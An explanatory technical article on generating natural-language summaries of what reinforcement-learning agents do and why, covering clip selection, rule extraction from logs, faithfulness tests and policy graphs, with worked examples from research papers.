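# Natural-language summaries of what autonomous agents do and why

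## What a behaviour summary is and what it is made from

A behaviour summary is a short account, usually in words, of what an autonomous agent tends to do and why. An agent is a program that repeatedly observes an environment and chooses an action, such as one that plays a game, controls a delivery robot or drives a simulated car. Many agents learn their behaviour through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the program receives a number, the reward, after each action and adjusts itself to collect more of it. Training usually produces a neural network that contains no rules a person could read, so anyone who has to choose between two such agents, or decide how far to trust one, has to judge them by their behaviour.

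Explaining behaviour is harder than explaining a single decision, such as labelling an image. Baier, Keane and colleagues point out in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that the usual tools for explaining single decisions can show which input features influenced an action, but not how that action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to handle what comes next. A plan can also run to hundreds or thousands of steps, and nobody wants an explanation of every step.

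### A room with a key and a door

A room drawn on a grid can illustrate the parts of a behaviour summary. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021), a technical report from the AI company DeepMind, uses one that holds an agent, a key, and a door with a reward behind it. Each run starts with the agent and the key in random positions and the door randomly open or closed. The agent has to fetch the key first if the door is closed, but can otherwise walk straight through. The run ends when the agent picks up the reward.

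An episode is one such run. The policy is the rule the agent uses to turn observations into actions, and the trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations, actions and rewards from an episode.

Researchers usually write this setting down as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and "partially observable" means that the agent may see only part of the state. In the version that Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, use, the environment has a set of states, a set of actions, a set of observations, and four further ingredients:

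- T(s′ | s, a), the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s
- O(o | s, a), the probability of observation o
- R(s, a), the reward
- γ, a discount factor above 0 and at most 1; below 1, it makes a reward count for less the later it comes

The policy π assigns a probability to every action for each observation. A trajectory τ = (o₀, a₀, r₀, …, o_T) is a sequence of observations, actions and rewards, and N trajectories make up a buffer B = {τ₁, …, τ_N}. A summariser is a function that takes B and returns a text. It receives no other information about the agent, so anything in the text that the trajectories don't show is a guess.

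How much an agent sees can change its behaviour a good deal. In *SySLLM*, an earlier version of the same work, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) trained two agents on MiniGrid-Unlock, a similar game in which the task is to unlock the door. One agent had a wide view of the room ahead and the other saw only a three-by-three patch of squares. Over 500 episodes, the agent with the wide view succeeded 93% of the time and needed about 20 steps on average, while the other succeeded 77% of the time and needed about 44. A third agent, which picked its actions at random, never succeeded.

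### Logs and reruns

A user of an agent seldom has access to its network, and would learn little from it anyway. The user can have logs of the agent's trajectories in past episodes, and sometimes a simulator in which to run the agent again.

Logs support statements about what happens and how often, such as the success rates above or "the agent picked up the key in 48 of 50 episodes". The log of a grid game consists of arrays of numbers, so a system that writes text from it needs a captioner, a function that turns each observation or action into a sentence (for instance, that the agent is facing a locked door and has a key to its left). A summary based on these sentences cannot include details the captioner leaves out, such as the type of floor.

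That would have been a serious omission in another of the DeepMind experiments. Déletang and colleagues put two agents in a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the end of one arm. The floor was either grass or sand, and each type of floor always appeared with the pill on the same side. In ordinary runs, both agents went left with probability 0.996 when the pill was on the left. The researchers then switched the pill's position at random without changing the floor. One agent still went left for a pill on the left with probability 0.996. The other did so with probability only 0.536, close to chance, because it was following the floor and largely ignoring the pill.

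The arithmetic behind the drop is simple. In ordinary runs,

P(left | pill left) = Σ_f P(left | floor f, pill left) × P(f | pill left),

and a pill on the left always comes with the same floor, so an agent that obeys the floor gets it right every time. When the experimenter sets the pill's position, which the notation marks with "do", the sum becomes

P(left | do(pill left)) = Σ_f P(left | floor f, pill left) × P(f).

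Each floor now appears about half the time regardless of what the pill does, and the floor-following agent goes left in about half the runs. A summariser given only the ordinary runs would have had almost the same material for both agents and no grounds for describing them differently.

In a second maze, a grass or sand tile at the start indicates which end holds the reward, and the agent can see only one square around itself. Two agents, one with an internal memory and one without, reached the correct end in nearly every ordinary run. The researchers then pushed each agent to the opposite wall partway along the corridor. The agent with memory still reached the correct end with probability 0.996, but the other did so with probability only 0.107 after one cue and 0.004 after the other, because it had been storing the cue in its position by keeping to one side of the corridor. Based on logs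 of its ordinary runs, a summary saying that this agent remembers the cue would have seemed fair.

Collecting logs requires little control over a simulator. Admoni and colleagues assume just two functions, one that resets the environment and one that takes an action and returns the next observation, the reward and whether the episode is over. Testing what caused an agent's behaviour requires more control. One method is counterfactual simulation, which reruns a situation with one thing changed to see whether the agent still acts as it did. The DeepMind simulator can do this by rewinding an episode to any step, making the change and continuing the run from there. If the random seed (the number from which a program derives all its chance events) is held fixed, any difference between the two runs is due to the change.

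Sometimes no simulator is available, either because the agent works in the real world and no realistic simulation exists, or because a company keeps its technology closed. Déletang and colleagues tried using a statistical model instead. They watched an unknown agent take a red pill in a room behind one gate and asked what it would have done had the other gate opened. Their model, built from two reference agents, one trained to collect red pills and the other green, gave a probability of 0.992 that the agent would still have taken a red pill. This estimate is reliable only if the unknown agent resembles one of the reference agents, and nobody can check it without a rerun.

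### Faithful and merely plausible text

A local explanation covers one decision in one situation, such as why the agent turned left at step 12, while a global summary describes behaviour across many situations. Summaries can be extractive or abstractive. An extractive summary is a selection of recorded moments, such as video clips, shown unedited. An abstractive summary is new text that states patterns found across those moments. Most systems that write in ordinary language produce abstractive summaries, so they have to get both the moments and the patterns right.

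*Explainable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai and Nagai, 2021) follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in splitting "why" into "how come?" and "what for?". In its example, a person asks a robot for a cold fizzy drink and the robot heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. "Your younger brother drank it this morning" answers "how come?". An answer to "what for?" gives a purpose, such as keeping a cold drink available for later. In the grid room, "because the door was closed" answers "how come?", and a rerun with the door open tests it directly. "In order to reach the reward" answers "what for?" and is harder to test, because the floor-following agent in the T-maze also seemed to be after the pill.

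Faithfulness is the degree to which a text matches what the agent does and what drives its choices. Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues ask for both halves of this, the actual behaviour and the factors in the decision. Plausibility is the degree to which a text seems right to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. The key-and-door room offers a clean case, because the DeepMind researchers trained two agents for it. One met both open and closed doors in training, and appears to pick up the key only when the door is closed. The other met only closed doors, and it always collects the key, even when the way is clear. Here are two sentences about that second agent:

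- Faithful: "The agent fetches the key before going to the reward, even if the door is already open."
- Only plausible: "The agent fetches the key when it needs to open the door."

The plausible sentence is more natural to write because it describes what a sensible person would do, and it is true of the other agent. Success rates would not reveal the error, because both policies reach the reward. If the logs covered only episodes with a closed door, both sentences would fit them, and a run with the door open would be needed to tell which one is wrong.

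Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, make this a common problem because they are trained on a great deal of text about how people behave around keys and doors. Admoni and colleagues warn that using them carelessly risks producing fluent descriptions that do not reflect the policy. A hallucination is a statement in generated text that the recorded behaviour does not support.

### The alternative: showing clips

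Video of the agent at work is an alternative to text summaries, and it cannot hallucinate, but raw video can be too long. A self-driving car may spend an hour stuck in traffic, and a viewer who stops watching early may miss the one moment that matters. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) proposed an algorithm that selects which clips to show.

The algorithm looks for states where the choice of action makes a large difference. It relies on Q-values: Q(s, a) is the total future reward, discounted for delay, that the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The importance of a state is the gap between the best and the worst action,

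I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a).

Suppose that the grid room gives a reward of 1 and that γ is 0.9. An agent standing next to the reward can step onto it at once, so its best action is worth 1. Its worst action is to step away, which delays the reward by two moves and is worth 0.9² = 0.81, so I(s) = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. In a far corner, the agent must make ten moves before the one that collects the reward. The best action there is worth 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 and a step in the wrong direction is worth 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28, so I(s) ≈ 0.07. The first state would therefore go into the summary ahead of the second. But if the corner also had a lava tile beside the agent that ended the episode with no reward, the worst action there would be worth 0 and I(s) would rise to about 0.35, making the corner the more important state.

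In the published experiments, HIGHLIGHTS ran each agent through 50 simulated games and kept the five most important states, replacing the least important whenever it found a more important one. Each clip showed 40 consecutive states, ten of them after the important one, and a minimum gap kept the clips from overlapping. But important states often resemble each other, and a viewer learns little from five clips of the same narrow escape from a ghost. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary and replaces that one if the new state is more important, so less important but different situations stay in the summary.

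Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV by having people watch clips of two Pac-Man players and choose which should play on their behalf. Among 40 participants, the odds of picking the better player were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with randomly chosen clips, and about 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. In a second group of 48, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved on HIGHLIGHTS for the pair of players closest in skill, but made no significant difference for the other two pairs. Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had picked the better player.

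Q-values come from inside the agent, so someone who has only logs cannot compute I(s). They are also the agent's own estimates, so a badly trained agent may fail to recognise a dangerous situation, and the summary will then omit a moment that a buyer or safety inspector would want to see. Amir and Amir acknowledge this, and add that the measure works poorly when there are many possible actions, because the worst of them may be one that no agent would consider.

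Viewers have to work out the pattern themselves, even from well-chosen clips. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which describes a similar way of selecting clips, reports that users sometimes could not tell which part of the behaviour a clip was meant to highlight. Viewers also generalise in different ways. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) considers two of them. A person may infer the agent's goal and predict its actions from that, or may expect it to do what it did in the most similar clip. The paper's study with people, which used a grid world and a simulator of HIV treatment, found that people use different approaches in different contexts, and that a summary built for one can work badly for the other. In the test by Admoni and colleagues, most participants preferred a written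 summary to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. A written summary states the pattern directly, so the risk of drawing the wrong conclusion shifts from the viewer to whatever wrote it.

### Early narrating systems

Programs that report on their own behaviour in sentences are older than most of this research. *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) described Debrief, which answered questions about the missions of a simulated fighter pilot. A user could ask for a summary of the mission, select a line in it and ask for the reason. Debrief then restored the situation from memory, checked that the pilot program would make the same decision again, and removed features of the situation one at a time. If the decision changed, the removed feature was part of the reason. Explaining the decision to start using weapons took seven such replays, two to establish that the enemy aircraft mattered and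 five to find which facts about it did. Debrief needed direct access to the pilot's decision program and could miss the reason for a decision that depended on something being absent. It covered 66 types of event with 259 words and phrases, and the US Naval Reserve pilots who tried it found the explanations very useful for checking the simulated pilot's behaviour. Later in the 1990s and in the 2000s, commentary programs described matches in RoboCup, the robot football competition, as they happened, first from simulated games and then from live ones.

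A 2016 paper by Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso, reprinted in Veloso's *Transparency in Robot Autonomy* (2017), describes an office robot at Carnegie Mellon University that recounted its routes. Three settings let the listener adjust the account. Abstraction sets the vocabulary, from map coordinates up to corridors and kitchens. Specificity sets the amount of detail, and locality sets whether the account covers the whole route, one region or the area around one landmark. For a trip between two floors, the fullest setting gave a sentence for each stage, from the starting office through the lift and past the kitchen to the destination's door. A brief setting gave "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor." Over 24 routes, detailed narratives averaged between 55 and 104 words depending on the vocabulary, and the shortest kind averaged between 10 and 18. The researchers counted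 words and numbers but did not test whether listeners understood the robot any better. The program filled in hand-written sentence templates from the robot's map and route plan, so it could report where the robot went but not why it preferred that route to another.

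## Turning a controller's rules into sentences

The Carnegie Mellon robot could describe its route, but not the conditions under which it would have behaved differently. Hayes and Shah (2017) set out to provide those conditions in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*. Their system answers questions about a robot's controller, the part of its software that chooses actions. It works from records of what the controller does, so the controller can be a hand-written program or a trained neural network. They intended the system for human co-workers, who may not be able to find the part of a robot's behaviour that concerns them even if they can inspect its code.

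### From a log to a sentence

A programmer first annotates the functions and variables in the robot's code that affect its behaviour. As the robot runs, the annotations log its states and actions. The system uses this log to build a model of the environment, which records what follows from each action, and a model of the controller, which records what it does in each state. When a person asks a question, the system matches it to one of three templates, "When do you do __?", "What do you do when __?" or "Why didn't you do __?", and looks up the relevant states.

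The words for the answer come from predicates, which are yes-or-no tests on a state, each with a phrase in ordinary language attached, such as "the battery is low". The system applies every predicate to each state and records the results as a row of ones and zeros. It then searches for the shortest combination of predicates that is true of all the states in question and false of the others, and puts their phrases into a sentence.

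Suppose that a delivery robot has three predicates, and that its log shows it recharging in these four kinds of state and no others:

| Battery is low | Carrying a parcel | In a corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

A literal answer to "When do you recharge?" would list twelve facts. The Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a method from the 1950s for simplifying logical expressions, shortens it by merging rows. Rows 111 and 110 differ only in the last digit, so the corridor makes no difference there, and they merge into 11–. Rows 101 and 100 merge into 10– in the same way. These two results differ only in the second digit, so they merge into 1––. Only the battery is left, so the answer is "I recharge when the battery is low."

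Often the rows only partly merge. Suppose the robot finishes its delivery first if it has a parcel and is in the corridor. Row 111 then drops out of the list, and the other three reduce to 10– and 1–0. The answer becomes "I recharge when the battery is low and I am not in a corridor, or when the battery is low and I am not carrying a parcel." This is accurate, but it is hard to see that it describes a simple rule with one exception.

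For the "What do you do when __?" template, the system does the reverse. It finds the states that fit the condition in the question and reports the actions the robot took in them.

The answer to "Why didn't you do __?" is the difference between a description of the robot's present state and a description of the states in which it takes that action. Suppose the original robot, with a well-charged battery, carries a parcel down a corridor past the charging point (011), and someone asks why it didn't recharge. The robot recharges in states described by 1––. Those include states in which it is carrying a parcel in a corridor, so the battery is the only difference, and the answer is "because the battery is not low".

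If several things differ, the shortest answer can mislead. For example, a robot might recharge only when its battery is low and it has no parcel (10–). In state 011, either "the battery is not low" or "I am carrying a parcel" is enough to tell the present state apart from every recharging state. An algorithm that looks for the shortest expression will give one and leave out the other. A user who hears about the parcel and takes it away will be surprised to see the robot drive past the charger again.

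### What "because" can mean here

These answers come from logs, so "because" means only that the condition and the action occur together. This can mislead, as with the T-maze agent that followed the floor instead of the pill. If the floor is grass exactly when the pill is on the left, ordinary runs contain only two of the four combinations of the predicates "the pill is on the left" and "the floor is grass". Both are true when the agent goes left, and both are false when it goes right.

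The Quine–McCluskey algorithm can treat combinations that never occur as "don't cares", counting each as true or false depending on which makes the expression shorter. "I go left when the pill is on the left" and "I go left when the floor is grass" are then equally short and fit the log equally well, so an arbitrary tie-break decides which one the user reads. The algorithm can instead count the missing combinations as cases where the agent does not go left, but this produces "I go left when the pill is on the left and the floor is grass", which is longer and no better supported by the log. Only rerunning the agent with the pill moved would supply the missing combinations.

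Hayes and Shah tested their system on a part-inspection task, a grid world and the cart-pole task, in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. The controllers used conditional logic ("if this, do that"), tabular reinforcement learning, which keeps a table of values for states and actions, or deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with the question "when do you inspect a part?" and the answer "I inspect a part when that part is the wrong size or shape".

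That answer would be useful to someone on the factory floor. Hayes and Shah also claim that the system helps non-experts diagnose faults, but their evidence is a set of sample questions and answers. They did not test whether people could use these to find a fault. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) later adapted the question templates to teams of robots and included a test with people.

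### The cost of a short answer

With n predicates there are 2ⁿ possible rows, and the work of merging them grows roughly as 3ⁿ/n, which is 9 for three predicates, about 5,900 for ten and about 174 million for twenty. Hayes later worked on a faster method. Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes (2021), in *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation*, report that the 2017 approach took 60 to 120 seconds with ten predicates, and that the time rose exponentially as more were added.

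Their replacement is an integer program, a standard type of optimisation problem in which the unknowns are whole numbers, here 0 or 1. It gives each predicate j a cost c_j, such as the length of its phrase, and a variable x_j that is 1 if the text uses the phrase. It then minimises

Σ_j c_j x_j, subject to Σ_j u_ij x_j ≥ 1 for every state i that the text has to cover,

where u_ij is 1 if predicate j is true of state i. The computer works out the values u_ij in advance, which saves a good deal of time. With nearly 10,000 predicates to choose from, the program found an answer within 50 seconds.

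Some of that speed comes from accepting inexact answers. Tabrez and colleagues wanted a robot that could advise others, such as people in a burning building. In their example, fire blocks two squares of the central hallway, and no predicate picks out exactly those squares. Quine–McCluskey fails because it requires an exact description. The integer program instead produces "The center hallway is on fire", using a penalty term to discourage phrases that also cover the route people should take. This is accurate enough for an evacuation, since anyone who believes it will avoid the fire, but in a behaviour summary the same inexactness would produce a false statement about when the robot acts.

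### The 2026 repair

In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026), Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, most of whom work at the telecoms company Ericsson, revisited the 2017 method with industrial use in mind. They name three faults. First, the computation it needs grows exponentially. Second, it produces no description of an action that occurs under every condition. If the delivery robot had recharged at least once in each of the eight states, all the rows would merge into –––, leaving no phrase for the sentence. Third, it minimises each action separately, so the same condition can appear under different actions. A user might read that a car brakes when its speed is low and also that it accelerates when its speed is low.

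Terra and colleagues' system starts from about 10,000 logged steps of a trained agent, each consisting of a set of measurements and an action. It turns the measurements into words such as "low" and "high", and needs a threshold for each measurement. To find the thresholds, they train a small decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions learned from data, to predict the agent's action from one measurement at a time. The points where the tree splits become the thresholds, so the boundary between "low" and "high" falls where the agent's behaviour changes. If the median were the threshold instead, many readings might lie close to it, and nearly identical situations would then get different labels.

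A measurement can also have more than two levels. With five, the system codes "very low" to "very high" as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The next step, K-means clustering, sorts the states in which the agent took a given action into groups of similar ones, so the codes have to place "low" closer to "medium" than to "very high".

Each cluster then yields one condition. The system ranks the different states in the cluster by how often they occur and keeps the most common ones until they make up a chosen share of the cluster, called the inclusion threshold. Any predicate that has the same value in all the states it has kept goes into the condition, and the rest drop out. Suppose that a cluster contains 100 moments at which the delivery robot recharged:

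| Battery | Parcel | Place | Moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | yes | corridor | 45 |
| low | no | corridor | 30 |
| low | yes | office | 20 |
| not low | yes | corridor | 5 |

At a threshold of 70%, the system keeps the top two rows, which cover 75 moments. They share the same battery level and place, so the text reads "when the battery is low and I am in a corridor". At 90% it keeps three rows, which share only the battery level, and the text becomes "when the battery is low". At 100% it also includes the five odd cases, so the rows have nothing in common and the condition is empty. In the published experiments, 70% gave the best match with the agent's behaviour on average, and the match fell sharply at 100%.

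A template then joins the conditions with "and" and "or". The resulting sentences are dense. For example, an antenna-control agent's answer to "When will you uptilt?" begins with a condition on five measurements, which has a frequency of 19.31%, and continues with another five-part condition at 4.22%.

### Turning the text back into rules

Terra and colleagues' more widely useful idea is a test that measures faithfulness without a human judge. Someone who reads "I recharge when the battery is low" will expect a recharge whenever the battery is low. The test therefore converts the sentences back into rules and measures how often those rules give the action that the agent chose.

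When conditions for several actions hold at once, the rules select the action with the largest total weight. The weight that worked best for each condition was the share of moments under that condition at which the agent took the action. If "the battery is low" held at 200 moments and the robot recharged at 160 of them, the weight for recharging is 0.8. When no condition holds, the rules use the nearest condition.

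The researchers used an industrial simulator and three public test environments: cart-pole again, lunar lander and mountain car. In lunar lander the agent lands a spacecraft, and in mountain car it rocks a weak car back and forth to get up a hill. The table compares the 2017 method with the new one, averaged over many settings of each, when every measurement has just two levels. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines how often the rules are right when they choose an action and what share of the agent's uses of that action they identify. Duplicates are conditions that appear under more than one action.

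| Environment | Method | Agent's action matched | F1 | Conditions | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 2017 | no text produced | – | – | – |
| Cart-pole | 2026 | 73.2% | 72.3 | 13.6 | 3.8 |
| Lunar lander | 2017 | 42.8% | 35.1 | 56.9 | 1.9 |
| Lunar lander | 2026 | 41.4% | 28.9 | 24.4 | 2.3 |
| Mountain car | 2017 | no text produced | – | – | – |
| Mountain car | 2026 | 75.1% | 54.0 | 7.6 | 2.6 |
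| Antenna tilt | 2017 | 72.0% | 60.2 | 16.8 | 0.0 |
| Antenna tilt | 2026 | 72.6% | 52.4 | 17.9 | 3.7 |

The new method solves the problem of empty answers. In cart-pole and mountain car, every combination of "high" and "low" occurred under some action, and the old method produced nothing. But where both methods produced text, the old one had a higher F1 and fewer duplicates, even though duplicates were one of the faults the new method was meant to fix. The absolute figures are also modest. Cart-pole has only two actions, so random guessing would match the agent about half the time.

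Finer levels helped much more than clustering did. Averaged over all four environments, going from two levels to five raised the share of matched actions from 74.7% to 80.2% and F1 from 59.1 to 75.1, and cut duplicates from 2.9 to 0.8. It also lengthened the text from 15 conditions to about 20. In mountain car, F1 rose from 60.9 to 86.9. Then adjusting the thresholds to maximise F1 made the text more faithful, raising F1 to 88.9, but also more contradictory, raising the number of duplicates from 1.9 to 3.5.

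Terra and colleagues also used the rules in place of the agent. In mountain car, the five-level rules got the car up the hill in at least some runs, and the average run used 69% of the time limit, or 63% after the thresholds were adjusted. The rules did badly in cart-pole and lunar lander, where a few wrong actions at critical moments can ruin an episode. A text can therefore describe most of an agent's steps correctly but misdescribe those that decide the outcome.

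The telecoms case shows that reward is a poor indicator of faithfulness. The simulator has seven base stations and 10,000 users, and at each step an agent can tilt an antenna up or down by one degree or leave it in place. The agent receives a reward of 0.6 for adequate signal strength and 0.4 for adequate signal quality.

| Controller | Agent's action matched | F1 | Duplicates | Average reward per step |
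|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | – | – | – | 0.554 |
| Rules from the 2017 method, two levels | 72.0% | 60.2 | 0 | 0.527 |
| Rules from the 2026 method, two levels | 70.4% | 59.3 | 2.3 | 0.544 |
| Rules from the 2026 method, six levels | 80.2% | 70.7 | 0 | 0.505 |

Of the three sets of rules, the six-level rules resemble the agent most but earn the least reward. The new method's two-level rules earn 98% of the agent's reward, so an operator who wants to replace the neural network with something readable might prefer them, but they describe what the network does least accurately. Much of the jump in F1 at six levels comes from the richer vocabulary, since the methods score almost the same at two levels.

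The test has limits that the scores do not reflect. It marks the rules against the same log that produced the sentences, so fitting a pattern peculiar to that log raises their score. Even the ten trial runs in the public environments start from random seeds that the log also contains. When a situation fits no condition, which happened in 17% of logged states in lunar lander at two levels, the rules calculate the nearest condition, whereas a person reading the sentences would have to guess. The rules can also match the agent's logged actions without capturing what drives its choices.

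### A language model that only reads the question

The 2017 templates accept only questions in a fixed form. Terra and colleagues remove that restriction with a large language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which translates the user's question into a database query. The query retrieves the relevant steps from the log, and ordinary code then writes the whole answer without passing the numbers to the model.

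Their reasons are that language models are built for text rather than long tables of numbers, and that running one over thousands of logged steps takes a lot of computing power. They also tried three smaller models, Mixtral and two from DeepSeek, on the final step of putting the filtered data into words. The models left out some of the information and made mistakes in presenting the rest. These models were modest even when the paper came out, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest ones. The division of labour still has an advantage, because the database query is short enough for an engineer to check. If the model misreads the question, the user gets an accurate answer to a different question.

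### Learning the rules as a logic program

Inductive logic programming can also turn a log into readable rules. A program receives examples and a vocabulary, then searches for the shortest set of logical rules that accounts for the examples. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to trained agents. Each logged step becomes an example, for which the rules should yield the action the agent took and none of the other actions it could have taken.

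The predicates in such a program can contain variables, so a person can supply "there is a requested shelf in direction D at distance V" and the program finds the distance that matters. In a simulated warehouse where two robots fetch shelves, one learned rule moves a robot forward when it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one square to the north. Another turns it right when it is carrying a requested shelf and the delivery point is to the east.

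Veronese and colleagues evaluate the rules by their activation rate. For a given action, this is the share of the agent's uses of it that the rules would also have produced:

activation rate = (times the agent took the action and the rules imply it) / (times the agent took the action).

For all the warehouse rules together, the activation rate rose from about 8% early in training to a peak of almost 30%, so the rules left most of the robots' choices unexplained. The rules for picking up a shelf did much better than those for movement. A robot picks up a shelf in a specific situation, but it can turn right or make three left turns to the same effect, so no simple condition separates those two choices. The measure is also lenient. It does not count cases where the rules imply an action the agent didn't take, so a rule to move forward in every situation would have an activation rate of 100%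 for that action. Veronese and colleagues did not run a user study, and they present their measures as a complement to such studies.

### Who chooses the predicates

All these systems can describe only what someone has given them words for. Both Boggess et al. and Veronese et al. assume that users will specify the predicates. Terra et al. automate the thresholds, but their method still needs a state of named measurements, and they leave agents that work from images to future research.

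A missing predicate may leave no visible sign, as with the type of floor in the T-maze, or it may show up as a contradiction. Suppose the delivery robot puts off recharging whenever it carries medicine, but no predicate covers medicine. "The battery is low" will then appear both as a reason to recharge and as a reason to keep going. This suggests that duplicates and empty answers come partly from a vocabulary too coarse for the agent, which fits the fall in duplicates when Terra and colleagues added levels. A developer who finds the same condition under two actions has good reason to look for a missing predicate.

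Words can also change meaning. Terra and colleagues give the example of an expert who considers a signal-quality reading high above 13 decibels, while the agent's actions separate more cleanly at 10. Setting the threshold at 10 makes the rules match the agent's behavior more closely, but an engineer who reads "high" will still think of 13. Including the number in the text can prevent this misunderstanding, but makes the text somewhat harder to read.

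The right vocabulary also depends on the reader. Tabrez and colleagues point out that a visitor may not know what to do if told of a fire near Conference Room 3, but can act if told that the north half of the building is on fire. The vocabulary must suit the environment too. When the researchers placed predicates on the map at random, instead of basing them on rooms and hallways, good descriptions became harder to find and took longer to compute.

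Adding every predicate that might be relevant clutters the answers. Boggess and colleagues found that, with a direct adaptation of the 2017 method, the answer to a question about when a drone rescues a victim included irrelevant details about a fire and an obstacle elsewhere. They removed these with a filter based on what each task is known to require, which made the answers shorter and the computation faster. But this filtering relies on the agents attending only to what their task requires. If the drone had learned in training to wait until the fire was out, the filter would delete the detail about the fire, which someone looking for a fault would need to see.

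The choice matters even more when people can reply to the robot. Habibian and colleagues describe a 2023 system by Brawer and others that makes the 2017 approach two-way. After hearing that the robot inspects parts of the wrong size or shape, a person can tell it not to inspect parts based on size, and the robot temporarily changes its behaviour. This works only if the robot has a predicate for size. If the robot is responding to something it has no predicate for, such as a shadow on the conveyor belt, the person cannot tell it to ignore the shadow.

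## Summarising behaviour as a graph of situations, for one agent and for teams

A policy graph is a diagram that describes the whole course of an episode. Each node stands for a group of similar states, and each arrow stands for a move from one group to another, labelled with the agent's action and how often it made that move. With a question-answering system, users have to know what to ask, and each answer covers only one action or condition.

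Most versions run the agent many times, log every step, and sort the logged states into groups. For each group, they count how often the agent went to each group next and divide by the total to get frequencies. Finally, they label the groups and the arrows between them in words. A person can then write the summary, or a template can generate it, by following the arrows from the start.

### A graph with four nodes

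Suppose that a delivery robot makes 100 trips, each of which starts at the depot with a parcel and ends when the robot hands the parcel over. Its log contains these moves:

| From | Action | To | Times | Share of moves from that node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the depot | drive on | In the corridor | 80 | 80% |
| At the depot | go to charge | At the charging point | 20 | 20% |
| In the corridor | deliver | Parcel delivered | 100 | 91% |
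| In the corridor | go to charge | At the charging point | 10 | 9% |
| At the charging point | drive on | In the corridor | 30 | 100% |

The written summary would be: "The robot usually drives straight into the corridor, but on one trip in five it charges first. From the corridor it nearly always delivers the parcel, but occasionally goes to charge instead. After charging, it always returns to the corridor."

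The summary can mislead even though every clause is based on a count. Suppose the robot had not charged at the depot on any of the ten trips when it turned back to charge. It then turned back on 10 of the 80 trips without a depot charge, or 12.5%, and on none of the trips with one. The corridor node merges the two cases and gives 9% for both. Anyone following the arrows would expect the robot to charge twice on 2 or 3 trips in 100, but it never did.

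The mistake comes from the Markov assumption, because the robot's next move depends on both the current node and whether it has already charged. Splitting the corridor node into "already charged" and "not yet charged" would correct the mistake but add a fifth node.

### Splitting states by their value

*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) introduced abstract policy graphs, which use the agent's own estimates to group states. The algorithm needs a log, the policy and the value function V(s), which gives the total future reward the agent expects from state s. Each state is a list of yes-or-no features.

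The algorithm starts with one group for each action. It then calculates how much each feature matters within each group:

I_f = (q₀ − q₁) √(p₀ p₁),

where q₀ and q₁ are the average values of the states without and with feature f, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of such states in the group. It finds the feature with the largest I_f, ignoring the sign, splits that group in two along it, and repeats until no feature in any group exceeds a chosen threshold.

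Suppose half the states in a group include a parcel, and the average value is −2 with a parcel and −8 without. The importance of the parcel is 6 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 3, so with a threshold of 1 the algorithm splits the group. If the type of floor changes the average value by only 0.1, its importance is at most 0.05 and the algorithm ignores it.

The record of splits gives an exact condition for belonging to each node. The test environment, PrereqWorld, is a simulated workshop in which the agent has to make one item out of others, some of which need further items. In one graph, a node contained every state in which items 2 and 3 were present, and there the agent made item 1, which required exactly those two. An engineer could check this against the rules of the workshop, but the diagram showed only numbered nodes and actions, so a layperson would have learned little from it.

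Topin and Veloso tested how well the graph generalised from part of the state space. In workshops with 15 items (32,768 possible states), a graph built from 10% of the states that did not end the task was over 93% accurate at identifying which features mattered in a state. With 80% of those states, accuracy reached 98.7%. Predictions of the agent's later actions were consistently correct when making an item always had the same effect. When it was random whether the ingredients were used up, accuracy fell steadily for actions further ahead, as expected from the Markov assumption.

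The graphs also stayed small. As the workshops grew from 32 states to more than a billion, the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items. However, the researchers kept the expected length of each task close to twice the number of items, and they suggest that graph size depends more on the number of steps to the goal than on the number of states. They computed the policies and values with value iteration, an exact method for small problems. A neural network's estimates would contain errors, which might cause the algorithm to split groups. A study with people was under way when the paper appeared.

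### Adding words: CAPS

*CAPS* (Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries; McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) makes graphs intended for people with no technical background. It needs fewer than 500 logged steps and a set of predicates written by the user.

It groups the states with CLTree, which scatters artificial points evenly across the space of possible states and trains a decision tree to distinguish them from the logged points. Regions dense with logged points become the groups. The data for each point include the agent's action and value estimate, so states that look alike but lead to different behaviour are more likely to fall into different groups. Pruning the tree closer to its root gives fewer, broader groups.

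CAPS chooses the depth of the tree that minimises

value error + average action entropy + α × number of groups.

The value error compares the average value of each group with the value implied by the groups it leads to. The action entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action within a group, and highest if it takes every action equally often. The penalty α sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for a smaller graph.

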